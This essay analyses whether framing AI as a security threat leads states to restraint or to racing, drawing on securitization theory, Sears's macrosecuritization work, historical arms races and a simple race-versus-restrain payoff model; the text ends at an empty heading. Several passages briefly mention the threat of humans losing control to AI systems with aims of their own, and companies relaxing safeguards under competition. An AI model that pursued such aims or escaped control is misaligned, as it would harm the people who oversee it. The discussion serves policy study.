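# Treating AI as a security threat: does it lead states to restraint or to racing?

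## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who developed the idea from the late 1980s onward. Researchers have since used it to study migration, disease, energy supplies, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined twenty-five American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, and found that some present AI as a danger to the nation and others as a danger to humanity.

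Describing AI as a security threat might lead governments to limit it or to build it faster than their rivals. Securitization theory explains how such a warning turns into permission to act, and at what points it can fail, but does not predict which course governments will take.

### Security as something people do with words

In the 1980s, critics of defense policy wanted governments to treat poverty, pollution and human rights as security questions alongside armies and missiles. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that these critics had adopted two assumptions from the establishment they were attacking, that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He drew instead on J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as when a couple marry by saying "I do". For Wæver, calling something a security problem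 is also a speech act. When a representative of the state says this about a development, they move it into a different category and claim a special right to do whatever it takes to stop it.

The claim has force because survival comes before everything else. If a state loses its sovereignty, its debates about schools or taxes no longer matter, so anything that could end its sovereignty takes priority. Wæver modelled this reasoning on war as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described it, in which each side has reason to use all its forces because the outcome is victory or defeat and the enemy is under the same pressure. The same reasoning can apply to a non-military matter, such as a trade dispute, once people believe that the state's existence depends on the result.

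Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full scheme in *Security* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out the steps. An issue can be outside politics, where governments ignore it, or political, where it goes through the usual debates, budgets and laws. To become securitized, it needs a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, who declares an existential threat to a referent object. The referent object is whatever supposedly has to survive, such as a state, an economy, a national identity or even an animal species. An audience, which may be the public or a smaller circle of political or military elites, then accepts or refuses the claim. If the audience accepts both the danger and the need for the proposed response, extraordinary measures become legitimate, such as the use of force, special powers and the suspension of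 civil rights.

Declaring an issue a security threat is only a securitizing move. In Buzan and Wæver's definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), securitization is a successful speech act, so even an alarming warning does not qualify if its audience rejects it. The scale of the harm does not decide whether an issue becomes a matter of security either. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments handle road safety with ordinary law, while since September 2001 they have fought terrorism with mass surveillance and wars.

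Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 contains every element of the theory. The actor was Prime Minister Tony Blair. The threat was the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held ready for use, and the referent object was Britain, together with its allies. The two audiences were the public and Parliament. According to a study by Paul Roe, summarized in the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Blair never won the public's moral support but did get Parliament's formal agreement. The extraordinary measure, the invasion, went ahead. In the United States, George W. Bush made much the same case and also persuaded a majority of the public. Inspectors later found no such weapons. Under the theory, Iraq had still become a matter of security, because the audience with the power to approve the invasion had approved it.

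The British move could have failed at several points. Parliament would probably have ignored the same warning from an obscure member without the intelligence services behind it. It might also have disbelieved the threat, or believed it but refused to go to war on the ground that inspections and sanctions could contain Iraq, which would have left the matter to ordinary diplomacy. Blair would then have made a securitizing move without securitizing the issue, and he would have lost some authority because, as Wæver noted, whoever invokes security stakes authority on the outcome.

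### What helps a move succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described facilitating conditions, which make an audience more likely to accept a security claim but do not guarantee it. The claim needs to present a threat to survival, a reason for haste, and a way out that breaks the usual rules. The speaker's position matters a good deal, since a defense minister gets a hearing that an activist does not. The history that people associate with the threat matters too. Tanks at a border are readily seen as a threat, but an argument that is powerful in one period can sound absurd in another. Wæver added that the state must have the means to act on its claim, such as troops to stop an invasion or police to put down a revolt.

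Some features of a political system make it harder for an issue to become a matter of security. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) list several in *Variations of riskification*, a study of how four European cities adapt to climate change. Ministries and levels of government may share power, so that no single warning persuades them all. A society may have grown used to living with the danger. Long-established industries may resist the new description of the problem, and they often have the connections to do so effectively.

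### Why the founders wanted less security

The founders generally preferred desecuritization, "the shifting of issues out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary political bargaining, and they called it the better long-range option, as *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) recounts. The state and its elites decide what counts as a security problem, and the founders worried mainly that rulers could use the label to take control of an issue or to silence opponents. Emergency powers also tend to bring secrecy, and a public that cannot see the information behind a threat will find it hard to judge when the emergency is over.

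Wæver had Eastern Europe in mind. During the Cold War, its communist governments tied "order" to their own survival, which let them answer almost any demand for change with force and, as a last resort, with Soviet tanks. Reformers had to push for change without provoking that response. West German policy aimed to stabilize the existing regimes to remove their excuses for repression, and talk of human rights opened a negotiation over which contacts with the West a regime could fairly call interference.

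Earlier crises had ended when a new leader called for order and the elite complied. In Wæver's account, the security claim failed in 1989 because nobody wanted to make that call. He thought détente, the easing of East-West tension, had softened the regimes beforehand, though he did not credit it with directly causing their collapse.

The environment was a harder case for this preference, because the security label attracts attention and money, and activists had good reason to want both. Wæver still thought using the label was a mistake. Security policy developed its habits in dealing with enemies, and pollution involves no hostile intent. Those habits favor centralized state action, which the analyst Richard Moss considered a poor fit for most environmental problems. They also encourage people to think in terms of us and them, which leads them to overlook their own country's contribution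 to the damage. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers include environmental costs in their accounts. Some critics answer that the climate crisis is now dire enough to need emergency mobilization, and the founders' position allows for that. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* quotes Wæver accepting that responsibility will occasionally require securitization "in order to block the worst".

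Desecuritization is also hard to do on purpose. A minister who announces that something is no longer a threat is still discussing it in terms of threats. When an issue leaves the emergency agenda, a new enemy may take its place, or the issue may drop out of public debate while some people remain in danger.

### Who has to agree, and does anyone have to speak?

The theory depends heavily on the audience, but its founders wrote little about it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, which gives researchers almost nothing to measure. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign that the audience has accepted the claim, but policies change by degrees. A deeper problem is whether the audience needs to agree at all. Either saying "security" is enough to make an issue a security matter, the way saying "I promise" makes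 a promise, or the audience must also agree. Several of the critics discussed in *‘Securitization’ revisited* think the founders never chose between these positions.

Wæver conceded that the concept of "audience" needed a better definition, and later scholars have supplied part of one. In his reading of the Iraq case, Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. This suggests a workable rule, which is to look for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act. The rule works well where a constitution names the body that must consent, but less well for macrosecuritization, which groups many national concerns under one larger threat. Buzan and Wæver indicated that the audiences for macrosecuritization are very difficult to identify.

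Paris School scholars doubt that speeches matter as much as the founders of securitization theory supposed. Didier Bigo looked instead at police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whose daily work has joined migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single field of suspicion. Thierry Balzacq traced how the European Union's shared databases helped create such a field and turned some of their users into security professionals. Basaran showed that ordinary laws set up the waiting zones inside airports, which an outsider might take for an emergency measure. McDonald also argues, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, that the framework is too narrow because it covers only what dominant actors say, and only the moment at which they say it.

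*Reconstructing desecuritisation* replies that a routine that runs without speeches may rest on a "prior green light", an acceptance repeated so often that nobody asks for it any more. If that acceptance was never given, someone can expose the practice, and the politicians formally in charge must then defend it or cut it back. Vuori defends the focus on speech partly because it holds people responsible when they call something a security matter. These arguments answer the criticism fairly well on who gave permission, but less well on timing, since officials may have treated something as a danger for years before any leader gives the speech.

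### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Governments can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) separates threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. An army massing at the border is a threat, while houses on a flood plain are a risk. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar distinction to compare Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who favor the risk-based approach for AI, adapted the scheme, with normal politics as a third category.

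| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture of the problem** | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and adapt |
| **Aim** | Defense against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, weighed against other goods |
| **What it licenses** | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action without the usual constraints | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |

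Policies do not always fit a single category. Sweden's 2018 climate adaptation strategy presents climate change as a controllable risk, but Englund and Barquet found in *Threatification, riskification or normal politics* that the work used familiar tools such as research, expert recommendations and risk assessments, much like any other policy.

Scholars also disagree about how risk-based framing relates to securitization. Barquet and colleagues treat it as a milder form of securitization, between normal politics and the full version, whereas Corry treats it as a separate process. Corry's version is more useful for judging what governments do, because declaring an emergency frees a state from its ordinary rules, while adding a safety margin mostly leaves them in place. But Barquet and colleagues warn that risk-based framing can leave decisions to technical experts working far from public view,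 and that portraying danger as everywhere may lead to wide controls over the population.

### Restraint and racing

Successful securitization permits a state to take exceptional measures but does not determine which ones. A state can cite survival as its reason for giving up a weapon or for starting a crash program to build one.

Restraint means that a state accepts binding limits on its own development, deployment or use of a technology, whether through a treaty, a domestic law or a unilateral decision. Racing means that a state speeds up development, or accepts lower safety standards, because of what a rival is doing or what people believe it is doing. A government that skips safety tests for fear of a rival's program is therefore racing, even if that program turns out not to exist. Fast growth alone does not count as racing, so a government that spends heavily on AI to improve its hospitals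 does not qualify, even if it ends up ahead.

States can start racing without aggressive intent, through what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the security dilemma. One state takes steps to feel safer, a second cannot tell whether those steps are defensive and takes its own precautions, and both end up less secure.

Export controls aimed at a rival are not restraint. A government that stops its chipmakers from selling to another country limits what that country can build, but its own laboratories can still train whatever systems they like. They may feel more pressure to do so if the controls were meant to protect a lead. The exporting country's companies lose customers, and the controls might even slow the technology worldwide, but they set no limit on development at home. If the same government also capped the size of the systems its own companies could train, only the cap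 would count as restraint. Counting the export controls as well would mean grouping states that are trying to win a race with states that have left it.

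## Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

How a government can sensibly respond to a warning that AI threatens survival depends on whose survival is at stake. If the danger is that a rival country will build powerful AI first, the obvious defense is to build it first. If the danger is that nobody will be able to control the technology, beating the rival does not help, because the winner's system is as dangerous as the loser's. Both accounts are now common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of the first. They give a version of the second themselves, warning that a race could end with people losing control of their future to AI.

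National securitization presents the nation as the thing to protect, usually from a rival state, while humanity securitization presents humanity as the thing to protect, usually from the technology itself. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that the contest between these two accounts largely determines whether great powers contain a danger to everyone or make it worse. He built on Buzan and Wæver's work on why security politics is mostly about states.

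### Why nations hold loyalty better than humanity does

The Copenhagen School had concentrated on what it called the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole. At this level, collective units, usually states, treat each other as friends or enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver recalled two reasons for expecting most securitization to happen there. These units can easily present each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for security claims on behalf of single persons or the whole world.

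The Doomsday Clock illustrates the difficulty of finding an audience that can act on a warning about humanity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, uses the clock's distance from midnight to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. *A Timely Prophet* (Vuori 2010) analyzes the resets as securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object. News organizations report each new time, but humanity has no legislature that can vote on a response, whereas a defense minister who gives a similar warning about the nation can ask the national legislature for money and powers.

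Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read Buzan and Wæver as arguing that states and civilizations last better as referent objects than humanity does, perhaps because they face a clearer "other", which strengthens their sense of who they are. People who disagree about taxes and religion may still feel that they belong together when a neighboring army mobilizes. Humanity as a whole faces no such army, so its enemies would have to be things like a virus or a warming atmosphere, which have no intentions. AI may be a partial exception, since people who fear losing control of it describe systems with aims of their own, which would look more like an enemy. Still, people probably find it easier to fear a foreign government they already distrust.

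Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought their earlier work had understated how much securitization happens above the middle level. They called this macrosecuritization, and the Cold War is the standard example. Governments on each side treated their local fears as part of a single worldwide struggle, which often held smaller conflicts in check. Greece and Turkey, for example, belonged to the same alliance against the Soviet Union despite their quarrel over Cyprus. Some scholars see this as grounds for hope about AI, because a big enough common danger might take priority even over the rivalry between the United States and China.

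The Cold War also shows why that hope needs qualifying. It was a macrosecuritization, but its referent objects were the West and the socialist world, and each side saw the other as the threat. Both sides also spoke for mankind, through liberalism and communism. The literature calls these creeds inclusive universalisms because they promise a better life for everyone. A state that acts on such a creed can behave exactly like a state defending itself, and a government could sincerely say that it was racing to build AI for the good of humanity. A larger threat can subordinate a rivalry between great powers only if they share that threat.

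### Two stories about the same danger

In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears argued that governments had two frameworks for security and that neither suited human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction. National security protects the state, and human security protects individuals from harms such as violence and poverty. He proposed a third framework, existential security, to protect humankind as a whole, and warned that applying the national framework to these dangers could make them worse.

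*International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* followed in 2021 and gave the idea a material basis. Sears compared the "forces of destruction" of a period with the means states use to protect themselves. Armies, alliances and a balance of power can protect a country against invasion, but not against the climatic effects of a large nuclear war, including one between two other countries. Sears called this condition survival interdependence and concluded that the old methods no longer provide the survival that justified them.

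If that is right, states ought to have changed their methods, but mostly they have not. Sears tried to explain why in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He started from the fact that no world authority can both speak and act for humanity. The great powers therefore decide what happens to a warning about human survival, and a successful warning has to persuade these governments even though they fear one another. In a separate paper, he defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities could threaten humankind. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, Russia and China qualified.

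In Sears's account, these governments hear two competing stories. Scientists or diplomats might tell them that a new weapon endangers everyone and that the solution is mutual restraint, with inspections and some loss of sovereignty. Generals or rival politicians tell them that an enemy may get the weapon first and that the solution is to stay ahead. Governments can seldom do both, since a state that opens its laboratories to foreign inspectors gives up the secrecy its lead depends on. If the first story prevails among the great powers, they can see one another as partners facing the same danger, and agreement becomes possible, though Sears did not think it automatic. If the second prevails, they fear their rivals more than the weapon, and the security dilemma drives their decisions.

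Three variables influence which story prevails. The first is whether the distribution of power among states is stable. A government that expects to be roughly as strong in ten years as it is today can wait while diplomats negotiate, but one that sees a rival catching up may think even a short delay is dangerous. A new technology can itself upset the distribution of power, so trust is harder to build in the technology's early years.

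The second variable is the power and interests of the domestic actors trying to persuade the state. In the 1940s, atomic scientists knew more about the bomb than anyone else, but the military had a permanent place in government and little wish to hand the weapon to an international body. The third is what leaders believe. Two presidents with the same intelligence reports might disagree about whether the other side would cheat or whether the experts were exaggerating.

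In Sears's theory, these variables affect which story leaders accept, and the story affects what they do. He did not suppose that a better speech would have been enough to change the outcome.

### The cases

Sears studied three cases in depth. The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, from 1942 to 1946, began with some promise but failed. The negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972, produced a treaty that banned a whole class of weapons. The third case is AI from 2014 onward. He examined seven other attempts in less detail. Together, the ten cover six dangers.

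| Danger | Attempts at macrosecuritization | Partial successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | International control of atomic energy, non-proliferation, nuclear winter, prohibition | Non-proliferation and nuclear winter |
| **Biological weapons** | The Biological Weapons Convention | The convention |
| **Ozone depletion** | The ozone hole | The ozone hole |
| **Climate change** | Global warming, the later "climate emergency" | None |
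| **Artificial intelligence** | Warnings since 2014 | None |
| **Biodiversity loss** | Warnings of ecological collapse | None |

Sears found that national securitization had prevailed in every significant failure. The four partial successes also matter to his argument, because they count against the simplest realist view, that states without a world government will always put their own power first. Great powers have sometimes agreed to act against a common danger, even at the height of the Cold War.

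Sears's finding on AI predates most of the public warnings and legislation. He defended the dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), a month before the release of ChatGPT. He died in a fire in Montreal the following March. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he had been proposing another paper on AI and great power politics. His finding describes how governments treated AI when few voters had heard of the danger, and it should not count as a forecast of what they would do once many had.

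### Is the argument circular?

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Because this definition includes the insufficient response, the claim that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger is true by definition and cannot be a finding from case studies.

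This is harmless if the term only labels an outcome. Using the outcome to identify its cause would be a serious problem, because no case could then count against the theory. Suppose a government hears that a weapon endangers humanity and builds it anyway. A historian might infer from the decision to build that the national story had prevailed, and then use the national story to explain the decision.

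Sears has a fair reply, which is that researchers can look for the story and the response separately. They can read cabinet minutes and speeches from before the decision, but they must be willing to accept evidence that a government sincerely feared for humanity and still raced. They can also observe two of his variables, the distribution of power and the position of domestic actors, before anyone knows the outcome. Leaders' beliefs are harder to observe this way, since historians often infer them from what the leaders did.

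The word "sufficient" is also a problem because scholars can apply different standards to the same history. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, whereas Sears counted two of the nuclear attempts as partial successes. Governments might also do enough about a danger without accepting that it threatens humanity, perhaps for commercial reasons. The definition handles that case badly, since macrosecuritization would have failed even though everyone was safe.

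Whether nuclear non-proliferation counts as restraint depends on the standard. The 1968 treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals, subject to a promise to negotiate about disarmament, while most other countries agreed never to build nuclear weapons. Those other countries were restraining themselves, but the great powers were largely denying the weapon to others, which is not restraint. The treaty's success is therefore much weaker evidence than the ban on biological weapons that the United States and China might limit their own AI programs.

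The number of cases is also small. Even if each of the three variables had only two values, there would be eight combinations, and Sears has three detailed cases to tell them apart. The wider set of ten helps less than it seems to, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The nuclear cases are not independent, since the failure to control atomic energy in 1946 created the arsenals that every later nuclear campaign had to deal with. Sears did at least study failures, which *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization* says scholars of securitization generally neglect. His cases are strong evidence that the two stories compete and that the national one usually has the advantage, but much weaker evidence of how often the outcome would have been different had the other story prevailed.

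### Protecting the nation from what?

The biological weapons case fits the theory less well than its place among the successes suggests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled their programs for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States gave up its program partly to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. In this case, framing the weapons as a national security matter appears to have led to restraint.

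Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object, meaning whom or what a government sets out to protect, matters less than how it frames the threat and which protective measures it takes. They use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between negative and positive linkage. In negative linkage, states define each other as the threat, so each one's security measures endanger the rest. Linkage is positive when states share a definition of the threat, so that what one does for its own sake also protects others. For example, if a state required AI developers to build in safeguards against the design of biological weapons purely to protect its own citizens, people in other countries would be safer too.

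Sears's two categories each combine a thing to protect with a thing to fear, and this objection separates them. A government can try to protect its nation from a rival or from the technology itself, and only the first pushes it toward racing. It can also try to protect humanity from a hostile power, as both sides in the Cold War believed they were doing. On this reading, whether states race depends mostly on what they fear, rather than on what they want to protect, as Sears argued. A modified form of his theory still holds, because the two usually go together. People who talk about the nation's survival tend to have a foreign enemy in mind, and their defense ministries are set up to deal with foreign enemies.

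Some of Sears's followers have moved in this direction. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the framework to nuclear weapons and argues for abolishing them. But he holds that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. Nuclear war would destroy states along with everything else. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He favors common security, which a state seeks with its adversaries instead of against them.

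Nuclear powers have not yet accepted this view, even though it is plainly in their interest. Lewis-Jones argues that this is because their weapons have become part of how they see themselves, so disarming would feel like a loss of identity. That may be true, but it suggests that appeals to national interest have limits too.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar appeal about AI. They give American readers three reasons to avoid a race: it could leave the United States behind, it could start a war, and it could lead to a loss of control over AI. The first two reasons would matter even to a government that cared only about its own country.

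### Who would speak for humanity?

Other critics accept that humanity securitization might work but question who would benefit. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears as the first scholar of existential risk to think systematically about what security means. But they doubt that the idea can be extended from the state to the planet without bringing the state's habits with it. Wæver based his account of security on the institutions of the 1940s and the Cold War, and Sears assumed that the logic of protection stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry think the result could be national security practices on a global scale.

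Their first worry is about the word "humanity". People have often defined it to exclude some human beings, and empires have justified much violence in the name of civilization. Talk of a single threatened species also hides how some countries and companies create far more of the danger than others, while others are far more exposed to it.

Hobson and Corry are also uneasy about treating distant risks as immediate threats. The conditions that make some future disaster possible never entirely disappear, so emergency measures against them could become permanent. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that technology may eventually make it easy for small groups to destroy civilization. They think this hypothesis leads to surveillance of the whole planet and preventive policing.

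Whoever defines humanity and chooses how to save it gains great power, and Hobson and Corry expect that power to go to "a global security elite" working within existing hierarchies. For example, the United States and China might agree that large AI systems endanger humanity and set up an agency to inspect computing centers everywhere, but exempt their own military laboratories. Such an outcome is more likely under Sears's theory than under his early article, because the theory relies on agreement among the great powers and gives other states almost no role.

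Supporters of the approach acknowledge the problem. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) accepts that establishing existential security would have a significant downside and a securitization risk of its own. The best reply is that national securitization also puts decisions in the hands of a small security elite, often in greater secrecy, and adds the danger of an arms race. The objection is also weaker when two governments accept inspectors in their own laboratories, because they give up some power, whatever they say about humanity. If they send inspectors only to other people's laboratories, they gain some power, and countries outside the agreement would have every reason to call it a cartel.

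## How national security framing can produce a race

A government can end up in a race without deciding to enter one. Once officials accept that a rival's AI program threatens the nation, they may take a series of steps that each seem prudent to them. They assume the worst about the rival's plans and make their own work secret. Experts who urge caution lose access to that work, safety margins shrink, and the rival notices enough of this to start doing the same. The government can stop at any point, but each step makes the next easier to justify.

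### From a named rival to thinner safety margins

Americans in technology and defense began to describe China as a rival in AI in 2017, after the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI was already warning US intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and saying that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

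Claims that a rival has a secret AI program are hard to dismiss, because nobody can prove that no such program exists. An intelligence agency will also be in far more trouble for overlooking a real program than for worrying about an imaginary one. Officials responsible for a nation's survival therefore tend to plan for the worst case, even with little evidence that the rival intends it.

A government that treats AI as a security threat has reason to keep its research secret from dangerous rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which discuss the harms of secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs. Ord pointed out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He expects that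 rivals would stay close behind an AI project with equally tight security, leaving little time for safety work at the end.

Secrecy also lets a government choose which experts it hears from. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The case against him rested largely on his past Communist associations, but the charges also mentioned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Race framing in one country can also weaken advocates of restraint in another. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai at which a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

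Racing then erodes safety margins. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the integration of AI into various military systems and argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes similar pressure on companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did. They typically gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

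Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of this change. The companies were also competing mainly with one another, so his evidence shows that rivalry shortens testing but is weaker evidence of what national security framing adds. Hegseth's order is more direct evidence, because he gave the military race as his reason for accepting the risk.

In the last step, the rival responds. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop between the United States and China. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. Beijing limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each side could then cite the other's measures as proof of hostility. China would probably have spent some of the $47.5 billion anyway, since the fund was its third of this kind in a decade.

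TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the loop ran much faster. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part, and the American team decided to block all chip exports to China. Within an hour of the start, the moderator had raised the estimated odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the most advanced chips are made. That estimate was the moderator's judgment and doesn't establish what Beijing would do, but the exercise does show how quickly experienced people can make decisions that bring them close to war.

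### What makes the security dilemma milder or worse

The rival's response is an example of the security dilemma, which exists to some degree between any two armed states. Yet many neighboring states go decades without an arms race. The American political scientist Robert Jervis attributed the difference to two conditions in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

One factor is whether attack or defense has the advantage. A state can protect itself without being able to conquer its neighbor when defense is easier, so the neighbor does not have to match every weapon the state buys. If attack is easier, whoever moves first may win, which makes waiting dangerous even for a state that wants peace.

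The other condition is whether a state can tell its neighbor's defensive measures from offensive ones. A tank division can invade another country, for example, while a fortress can't. If the difference is visible, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive weapons, and an aggressor reveals its own by buying offensive ones. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage and states couldn't tell the two kinds of measures apart.

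AI capabilities are hard for rivals to observe. Sarah Kreps notes, in the collection she wrote with colleagues, that analysts cannot count them the way they counted missiles, because the important advances are in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in the same volume, that the military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. A rival that sees a new data center being built therefore learns very little about how it will be used.

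Whether AI favors attack is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks decoys and other countermeasures would prevent this. But as Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might attack even if Fearon was right.

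The language of national survival matters a good deal here, because the claim that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world implies that attack has an overwhelming advantage. If officials accept this, they will behave as though they were in Jervis's worst case, whatever the technology can really do.

### Racing a rival who is not there

A state can race against a competitor that has dropped out or was never ahead. In 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used two American examples to warn policymakers about claims of new arms races.

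The Manhattan Project began largely from fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In 1942, as the Americans were organizing their effort, German officials decided against a full-scale program, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Americans kept working. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project at the end of that year because its original justification no longer held. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first nuclear test followed in July.

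The program continued partly out of momentum, but also because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Even so, it outlasted the threat that the government had used to justify it. By then it had laboratories, factories and a budget of about two billion dollars.

The missile gap was a mistaken belief that a rival was ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans thought the Soviets were building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his production lines, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of these missiles, probably about four, and that the United States was well ahead.

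Kennedy's government still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. Some of his advisers later recalled that fewer would have been enough, but that Congress would not have accepted a smaller force. People who had accepted the threat did not easily change their minds when better information arrived. The Soviet Union rapidly expanded its own missile force later in the decade, so the imagined Soviet lead may have helped cause a real competition in missile numbers. Because the Soviet Union was a real adversary with a missile program throughout, this is a weaker example of racing against nobody than the last months of the Manhattan Project.

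### A two-state game

A simple game with arbitrary numbers illustrates how beliefs like these can change a state's choice. Two states each decide whether to race or restrain themselves. If only one races, it gains G and the other loses L. Racing also risks a disaster in which each state loses D. The probability of disaster is p if one state races and q if both do.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
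|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 0 | −L − pD |
| **This state races** | G − pD | −qD |

Let G be 20, L be 60, p be 0.1 and q be 0.3. A state's best choice then depends on how bad it believes the disaster would be.

| Believed cost of disaster | Payoffs if the rival restrains | Payoffs if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D = 100** | Restrain 0, race 10 | Restrain −70, race −30 | Race, whatever the rival does |
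| **D = 250** | Restrain 0, race −5 | Restrain −85, race −75 | Do what the rival does |
| **D = 400** | Restrain 0, race −20 | Restrain −100, race −120 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

When D is 100, both states race and each ends up with −30, although each would have had 0 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 250, each state prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but prefers to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. When D is 400, restraint is in each state's own interest even if its rival races. Some theorists think the true value of D is in this range.

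Racing alone is worthwhile only if G is greater than pD, which with these numbers means D must be below 200. Matching a rival that is already racing is worthwhile if L is greater than (q − p)D, which means D must be below 300. Humanity framing raises D above these thresholds, while national framing raises the thresholds by increasing G and L.

If D is 250 and a speech about winning the century persuades a government that G is 30 instead of 20, racing alone brings a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 5, and racing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. If D is 400 and officials come to believe that falling behind would mean a loss of 90 instead of 60, restraint against a racing rival yields −130, which is worse than the −120 from racing too. A state that would have held back whatever its rival did will then race, but only if its rival does.

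Persuading one government may not be enough. If one state believes that D is 100 and the other that it is 250, the first will race and the second will follow. This fits Sears's view that a warning about a threat to humanity has to convince all the great powers.

In this game, a state that expects its rival to race considers only the extra danger from joining in, q minus p. If it believes that one reckless program is almost as dangerous as two, with p at 0.28 instead of 0.1, even a loss of 1,000 from a disaster gives it too little reason to hold back. Warnings that any single laboratory could end the world might therefore fail to slow a government that is convinced its rival will never stop.

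### Enmity, information and "Racing to the Precipice"

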